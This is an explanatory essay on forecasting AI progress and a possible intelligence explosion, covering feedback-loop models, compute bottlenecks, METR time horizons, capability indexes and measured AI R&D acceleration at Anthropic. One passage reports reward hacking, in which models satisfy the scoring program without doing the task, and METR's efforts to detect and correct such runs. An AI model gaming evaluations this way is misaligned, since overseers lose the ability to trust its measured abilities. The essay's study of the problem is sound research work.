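A company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. Under the smooth equation $dA/dt = A^2$, $A$ starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one year. If a gain of $A^2$ instead arrives once a year, $A$ goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. It soon becomes enormous but remains finite every year.

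Ord proves that a stepwise process of this kind has a finite-time singularity only if $A$ grows without bound over the generations and the generation times add up to a finite total. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on have no finite total, even though they also shrink towards zero. The size of each improvement matters little. If the generation times have a finite total, adding 1 to $A$ in every generation is enough. Otherwise, no improvement is large enough to produce a singularity in finite time.

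Any minimum generation time would rule out a vertical asymptote, and Ord thinks such a minimum very likely exists. An AI system might redesign its software tools in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades. The faster kinds of improvement would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed. Davidson and Daniel Eth have explored AI systems that reduce the generation time by shortening the training of their successors, but they don't suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

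On a path that Ord finds plausible, progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, and then levels off as the software approaches some ceiling. No single date marks the whole change on this path, and the most useful date to forecast may be when the growth rate starts to climb.

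The ceiling could be well short of perfect intelligence, because limits in hardware, the current kind of algorithm or the available training data might stop the process first. Ord also points out that $A$ measures efficiency, so the standard model describes an explosion of research labour, not of intelligence. Even an AI system with unlimited computing power might do badly at tasks where nobody can reliably score its answers.

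The process can still be fast without an asymptote. Ord notes that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, which would give the world a decade of progress every year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled an explosion that runs into limits. They guessed that the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year was about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten was about 20%.

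The finite limits also make the process hard to recognize from outside. A growth rate that rises by ten percentage points a month never produces an asymptote, though its first months, at 10%, 20% and 30%, look like the start of a hyperbola. Doubling times aren't enough to identify the process either, since they can shrink towards zero even when the generation time is fixed. Ord suggests governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

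### From a date to a distribution

The equation also treats progress as smooth, although research advances through separate discoveries at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with improvements that arrive at random times, each multiplying $A$ by the same factor. The better the AI systems already are, the sooner the next improvement tends to arrive. As in the original equation, an explosion is certain if the returns ratio is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but the model now gives a probability distribution for its date instead of a single date.

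The width of that distribution depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses Chan and colleagues' central values and an initial growth rate equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. Times are in months from full automation.

| Each improvement raises $A$ by | Mean time to divergence | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
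| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

If progress consists of many small improvements, chance mostly averages out and the smooth equation is a good approximation. If it depends on a few breakthroughs, the average wait for an explosion is longer, but an explosion within a year is also more likely. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because there is no agreed way to count ideas.

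In this model, with doubling-sized improvements, the expected time left before the explosion is always 4.2 times the current doubling time, and the percentage uncertainty around it stays the same as the explosion approaches. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the worked example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months at the start, so the government would have to begin before AI had fully automated the research.

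Waiting for proof of acceleration can leave little time to act. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who knows much more than a real one would, including every improvement and the starting rate. This observer has to distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If the improvements are 1% each, this takes about 6.6 months, which leaves ten. If they are doublings, it takes 17.3 months on average, which leaves less than two.

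Li and colleagues also found that a fixed deployment delay removes the divergence, whatever the returns ratio. In their delayed model, AI systems start doing research some months after they are developed, as they would if companies needed that long to train and release them. With a three-month delay and the same central values, the logarithm of $A$ eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain after 6.4 months and a trillionfold gain after another 6.4. The delayed model agrees with Ord's result about generation times. Growth on this scale would run into physical limits while $A$ was still finite.

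If companies diverted half of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety, the smooth equation would still diverge, but after 44 months instead of 16.7. To prevent the divergence, they would have to increase the diverted share as AI improved, to 47% when $A$ reached ten times its starting level and 85% when it reached a thousand times.

Uncertainty about the returns ratio matters more than any of this randomness. In the model, a ratio just above 1 guarantees an explosion, but the explosion could take decades. Li and colleagues chose a distribution for the ratio that matches the 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74% chance of a ratio above 1. In those cases the median time to divergence is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The chance of a longer wait falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, even though every one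 of these cases ends in an explosion.

Combining both possibilities gives roughly a 37% chance of divergence within 17.3 months of full automation, a 32% chance that it comes later but within ten years, a 5% chance that it takes longer than that, and a 26% chance that it never comes. These figures have all the problems of the estimates behind them, and Li and colleagues say that their own figures are not forecasts. Still, the spread shows that a single date of about a year and a half is a poor summary of the model.

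### Bottlenecks

AI systems that do research can generate ideas quickly, but many ideas need testing, and tests of new AI models use a lot of computing power. The basic equation includes only the computing power that runs these researchers, so it implies that a million of them with no spare chips for experiments would be as productive as a million well-equipped ones.

Modellers include experiments by making research effort depend on both labour and computing power. As in Nordhaus's tests, the result depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If labour and computing power have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers can only double the research effort while computing power for experiments stays fixed, so the explosion stops almost as soon as it starts.

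An elasticity of exactly 1 is less restrictive. If labour has a weight of $s$ and computing power for experiments has a weight of $1-s$, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by $2^s$, so the returns ratio falls from $\lambda/\beta$ to $s\lambda/\beta$. With Chan and colleagues' values, the ratio stays above 1 only if $s$ is more than 72%, so progress would slow down if experiments had half the weight. With an elasticity above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments.

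Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power were substitutes, which would leave room for a software intelligence explosion. When they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, the two were complements, so a shortage of computing power would hold research back.

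The difference depends on which experiments researchers need. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so a fixed stock of chips can run more such experiments every year. That helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they have to test ideas at close to full scale, and full scale keeps growing, the same chips run fewer useful experiments each year. Data from four companies over eleven years are not enough to show which is the case.

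Computing power could also grow, because AI could help design and make chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model that combines such feedback loops with the wider economy. Whether growth becomes explosive in that model depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly returns diminish in fields such as algorithms and hardware, and what share of tasks in each sector AI has automated. The possibility of making more chips weakens the objection that a chip shortage must stop the process. But Ord's point about generation times means that relying on new chips also changes the timing, because factories take much longer to build than software takes to update.

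Tasks that AI cannot do could hold back research, just as a shortage of experiments could. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper published by Chan's research centre, GovAI, argues that the feedback might overcome both this limit and diminishing returns. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. If the returns ratio were below 1, a workforce that large would still speed up research, but the gain would fade. In the first row of the earlier table, progress slows from the beginning, yet software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in under eight years.

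### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the larger claim that AI will improve itself far beyond the human level. He argues that the claim relies on implausible assumptions about growth, because good ideas get harder to find, research runs into bottlenecks, and physical resources are limited. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

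The feedback model already includes the first of these points, since $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas get to find. The model still explodes if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Ord answers the last point by noting that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so the same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in strength. Taking logarithms can't remove a vertical asymptote, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. These replies defend the possibility of an explosion, but they aren't evidence that $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or that it would stay larger while AI improved a thousandfold. Thorstad is right that a claim this strong needs such evidence.

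In an October 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad accepted the philosopher David Chalmers's reply to the objection that nobody can define intelligence, and he does not rely on that objection. Chalmers's reply is that if scores on a broad mixture of reasoning tests rose at an accelerating rate until they were far above the human level, learning that the tests did not measure intelligence would hardly be reassuring.

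In the same interview, Thorstad criticized people who defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, on which AI improves without accelerating and need not go far beyond human ability. He considers this a different claim that needs its own argument. He defines the singularity hypothesis as requiring accelerating growth, usually hyperbolic, that continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ord's results make that growth look harder to achieve, so Ord's and Thorstad's views on this point are closer than their conclusions suggest.

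A forecaster who wants to date Top-Expert-Dominating AI does not need the strong hypothesis, because a temporary speed-up might be enough to reach that milestone. But the forecaster must still estimate how large the speed-up would be and how long it would last, and experts disagree about both. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus on whether automating AI research is more likely to make progress accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each side can interpret the data through its own assumptions about how AI research works.

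## Extrapolating measured AI capability

To estimate when AI will reach a milestone such as doing all of AI research, forecasters look for a measure of AI that has grown steadily, fit a trend to it, choose the level that would count as reaching the milestone, and read off when the trend gets there. If the measure stands at $H_0$ on date $t_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches the level $H^*$ at

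$$t = t_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

Most of the disagreement is about which level to choose and whether $d$ will stay the same.

For a long time forecasters had no measure of AI capability. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky argued in 2021 that experts would fiercely dispute any scale. AI does not progress as a child does, since computers played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. He suggested tracking an underlying quantity, computing power, much as someone with a thermometer can predict that water will boil before any bubbles appear.

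### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

Cotra estimated the computation needed for training from biological "anchors", which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes in a review of forecasting models. One anchor is the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, it performs $10^{24}$ in $10^9$ seconds, or about 30 years. Another is all the computation that evolution needed to produce the brain, for which the highest estimate is $10^{52}$. Other anchors start from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome. The training that a model of that size needs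 depends on how long it must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution.

The date when training runs could reach a required amount of computation depends on three trends: chips get cheaper, algorithms need less computation, and companies spend more. If these trends multiply the effective size of the largest affordable training run by 1.3, 1.6 and 1.5 a year (invented figures), their combined effect is to multiply it by 3.1 a year. Going from $10^{26}$ to $10^{30}$ operations would then take about eight years. Crossing the whole range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{52}$ would take 57 years, even if spending kept growing at the same rate throughout.

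Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2052, with an 8% chance by 2030 and a 78% chance by 2100. Two years later her personal median was 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for calling AI transformative and partly because she was more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Companies have since passed the lowest anchor (GPT-4's training is usually estimated at about $2\times10^{25}$ operations) without producing transformative AI. That alone would be a reason to forecast later dates, but the abilities of the systems they did produce have moved forecasts earlier. By November 2026 Cotra was working at METR, and Mother Jones quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

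Like Kurzweil's extrapolation, Cotra's method dates only the arrival of enough computing power.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Karnofsky had also imagined AI systems that could do anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten seconds, and so on. He thought this kind of progress would be confusing to forecast from. METR, a non-profit, built a similar scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

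METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One of the longer tasks is to write code that processes payments in different currencies and time zones without charging anyone twice. Its instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts took nearly 24 hours on average.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, with software that lets the model use tools. Finally it fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

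$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^k}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = H$ the chance is one half, so $H$ is the 50% horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the model takes. When the model completes a task, it usually does so several times faster than a person.

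In January 2026, METR (2026) reported from an enlarged set of 228 tasks that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these figures, and with the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat from the January ones.

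The set had few tasks hard enough for the best models. Only 31 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the results no longer constrain the curve at the long end. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the two ends of that range are 15 months of progress apart. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

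METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's calculation allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor raises the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

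### From sixteen hours to a working year

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. If we start from 16 hours and use a working year of 2,000 hours to represent the Automated Coder (AC), the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which is almost exactly seven doublings. A working month of 167 hours is only 3.4 doublings away.

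| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 207 days, close to METR's original seven months | early 2028 | early 2030 |

Setting the threshold at year-long tasks instead of month-long ones moves the date back by ten months at the fastest rate and by two years at the slowest. METR's data provides no basis for choosing between the two thresholds.

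Extrapolating from newer data gives similar dates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR released on 20 November 2026, uses much longer tasks than before. According to a report by The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, and keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach a working month in spring 2027 and a working year in May 2028.

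Horizons have so far grown faster than the trend predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the seven-month doubling time that METR announced a few weeks later, the horizon would have reached about six hours by September 2026. The reported figure was about forty hours, though the comparison is rough because the task sets differ. Some of the speed-up may not last. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Companies can expand this training quickly at first by moving computing power into it, but eventually it can grow only as fast as their total computing power.

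### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years, because models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the replacement are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains METR's scale as one way round this, since any task has a human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is another. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests by assuming that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$ and each test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$, so that

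$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Epoch links old tests to new ones using models that were scored on both. It can then place a model on the scale even if that model was never given the easy tests. The units are arbitrary, and GPT-5 is set to 150.

By Epoch's own figures, the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Nobody knows what score an AC would have, so forecasters convert the index into time horizons to get a date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, says that the index has risen by about five points with each doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that ratio, 14 points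 a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months.

These rates agree well with METR's but only weakly confirm them, because the five-point rule comes from the same models' results on METR's own tasks. The index is more useful for estimating horizons that METR has not measured. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, close to the working week reported from METR's update.

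Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no scale of this kind can show how fast AI is improving. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but one point on a capability scale might be a small improvement in one place and a large one in another. He argues that test scores can show which of two models is better, but not how much better. The choice of scale doesn't affect when any particular model appears, but it can still matter to a forecaster because it changes which trend looks straight. A straight line through the logarithm of the time horizon and one through some equally reasonable scale would fit the past about as well and then diverge.

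### Reliability and cheating

Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, criticized using human time to measure difficulty and setting the standard at 50% success. He has a point about human time, since models that can do hours of programming still fail at some problems that take people a few minutes. Within METR's own tasks, though, human time is a good measure of difficulty. METR's 2025 post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes and rarely on those that take over about four hours.

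The 50% standard is a more practical problem, since nobody would employ a programmer whose work fails half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which for Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, a quarter of the 50% figure. That ratio implies $k = 1$ in the formula above, which would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks. If an AC must do a working year's task with 80% reliability, the horizon must double nine times from 4 hours, rather than seven times from about 16 hours. At four months per doubling, this moves the date from mid-2028 to early 2029.

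METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so requiring a higher success rate delays the date without changing the trend. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learned which tasks the model reliably completes could use it much more safely than the average suggests.

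Some measured successes are the result of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. METR searches for such runs by hand and with language models, and several people review the suspicious ones before changing a score. It has also removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to cheat on. Counting a cheating run as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have completed the task without cheating. If newer models cheat more often or less detectably, the overstatement grows over time and makes the trend too steep.

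### Benchmark tasks and real work

Real work is less tidy than METR's tasks. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats several differences given in METR's own paper: a program scores every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. (Witkin also thinks the sample of people METR timed is too small and biased.) METR rated the messiness of its tasks on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to Second Thoughts.

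METR accepts much of this. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. The November update includes tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These failures are stronger evidence against an early Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs research taste, than against an early AC.

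AI companies have begun to publish results from their own research, the work forecasters most want to know about. Naam calculates that models are 80% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for people who are new to a problem. Someone who knows the project may work up to ten times faster, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. A constant gap would only delay the date by about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing.

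OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we draw METR's kind of curve through the two figures for each month, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grows only from 13 minutes to 16. So Naam is right about dependable work, but the slowdown is much milder at the 50% standard. METR's reply that both horizons grow at the same rate may not hold outside its tests.

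This is a fit to two points, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. Taken at face value, a doubling every five months from 2.2 hours reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2030. If an expert can do in 200 hours what takes a newcomer 2,000, the trend only has to reach 200 hours, which it does in mid-2029. Both dates are well after the mid-2028 date from METR's scale, but neither puts AC decades away. The average also combines very different success rates, as OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

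### Whether any finite horizon is enough

A working year is a convenient threshold, but there is no strong reason to think it is the correct one. Second Thoughts suggests that most jobs involve little planning beyond a month, so a much shorter horizon might be enough. Managers already break large projects into smaller pieces. On the other hand, competent engineers can keep working on a project indefinitely, and their success rate may not fall below a model's at any project length. If so, an AI would need an infinite horizon to fully replace them, and it would never reach one at a constant doubling time.

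If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the horizon can become infinite by a finite date. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours in March 2026, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one. The horizon then reaches a working year in about December 2027, a thousand working years in about December 2028, and infinity in July 2029. The date depends little on which of these thresholds is used, but heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite in late 2032. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in the rate of acceleration can dramatically change the dates in AI forecasts generally.

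In METR's 2025 paper, a constant doubling time fitted the time horizons much better than a hyperbola did. Doubling times have been shorter since then, but METR's data do not settle whether growth is speeding up continuously or moved to a faster steady rate in about 2024.

### From a measure to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project built its forecasting model on METR's time horizons and ran into both problems. The model centres on effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI system with the efficiency of the methods. The modellers estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute, choose the horizon an AC would need, and calculate the effective compute that implies. They then simulate how quickly a leading company would get there as it adds chips and AI speeds up its research. Repeating the simulation with different assumptions gives a distribution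 over dates.

Forecasters have to judge what horizon an AC needs. According to AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one in early 2026 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings AC forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls such weaknesses "huge". Its forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, do not know which horizon corresponds to AC or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will curve upwards.

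They have since added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that AC requires. One uses the revenue of AI companies, which is useful because customers pay for help with real, untidy work. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had passed \$10 billion by early 2026. But three more years at that rate would bring it to \$10 trillion, roughly a tenth of world output, so growth must slow fairly soon whether or not anyone builds an AC.

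The forecasters prefer the other measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. A simplified version uses three of Kokotajlo's median estimates from August 2026: a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the added part, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The added part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

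Uplift is closer than time horizons to what AC means, because AC is about how much a company gains from AI coders. That makes the threshold easier to set. The threshold is 32 in the full model instead of 20, which delays the date by less than four months. Upward curvature also matters less than it does for time horizons, since the trend has only about four doublings to go and nobody has to extend it to infinity.

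All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which surprised the forecasters and somewhat reassured them. In August, their overall medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, but METR's investigation at Anthropic later led them to earlier dates. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the thresholds and the same simulation produced the dates.

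Current uplift is hard to measure, unlike current time horizons. Engineers can say how much faster they feel, but their estimates may be far off. If the uplift in August 2026 was 1.2 and not 2, the part above 1 would have to grow 95-fold instead of 19-fold, and Kokotajlo's other two numbers would give May 2029, a year later.

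## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

When a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives depends on how fast AI as a whole improves, not only on how much AI speeds up coding. An engineer who writes code twelve times faster speeds up AI progress by a much smaller factor. Until November 2026, outsiders had little reliable evidence of the size of either speedup.

### From faster workers to faster progress

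Suppose AI makes some tasks go 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone. Someone who does only the first kind of task becomes 12 times as productive. A company's research labour gains less, because people still have to do the remaining work, such as deciding which results to believe, at the old speed. If the faster tasks used to take up a share $p$ of all working hours, the company's effective research labour is multiplied by

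$$u = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/12}$$

With $p$ at 50%, this is only 1.8.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI progress speeds up by even less. Researchers look for what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, which are better algorithms and designs that get more capability from the same chips. This search takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and AI multiplies only the labour, by $u$, the search speeds up by a factor of $\sqrt{u}$. Progress also comes from training models on more computing power every year. If algorithms supply a share $s$ of the growth in effective compute, progress speeds up by a factor of $s\sqrt{u} + (1-s)$.

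The table takes $s$ to be one half.

| Share of work that goes 12 times faster | Research labour | Discovery of better algorithms | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 80% | 3.8× | 1.9× | 1.5× |
| 95% | 7.7× | 2.8× | 1.9× |
| 100% | 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

A 12-fold gain on some tasks could make AI progress either 20% faster or more than twice as fast, depending on how much of the work AI can't yet help with.

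Cotra works in the other direction, from faster progress to the research labour it requires. For overall progress to double while training compute keeps growing at the same rate, researchers have to discover better algorithms about 2.5 to 3 times as fast (which corresponds to $s$ between one half and two thirds). She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain, then squares it to get 4 to 9 times as much research labour. She guesses that today's figure is about 10 times, because months of faster research have already used up many of the easier ideas.

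A tenfold gain in this sense speeds up research more than a tenfold increase in staff would, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. Cotra compares it to a company whose researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring any number of people.

Squaring the speedup assumes that labour and experiments have equal weight. If labour had a weight of one third, the speedup would have to be cubed, which would require 8 to 27 times as much labour. Anyone who thinks experiments are the main bottleneck should therefore be more sceptical that AI has doubled the pace of progress.

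### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's models for free.

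METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result relies partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical document for an earlier model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with released models only, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the pace.

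The confidence interval covers only the statistical error in one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

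That judgement applies to well-specified tasks, because the tests in the index have answers that are easy to check. The acceleration could be smaller for work that needs taste or judgement, which is what separates SAR from an Automated Coder (AC). METR says it might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

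Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was helping, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

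Bot Mutiny adds two details that affect how much to trust the result. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Neither detail is a reason to think the central figure is wrong, but a second investigation at another company would be more useful than further argument about this one.

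### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarizes the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted.

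Ideas get harder to find, so sustaining twice the rate of progress requires research effort to grow twice as fast. If effort used to double every year, it now has to quadruple every year. If hiring and new chips still provide only one of those two doublings, something else has to provide the other each year. AI systems that keep improving can do that, but a single breakthrough cannot, because its effect on the growth rate wears off.

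This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the list of alternatives being complete. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR used to rule those alternatives out. METR reported that researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and that it cannot yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself, although some researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

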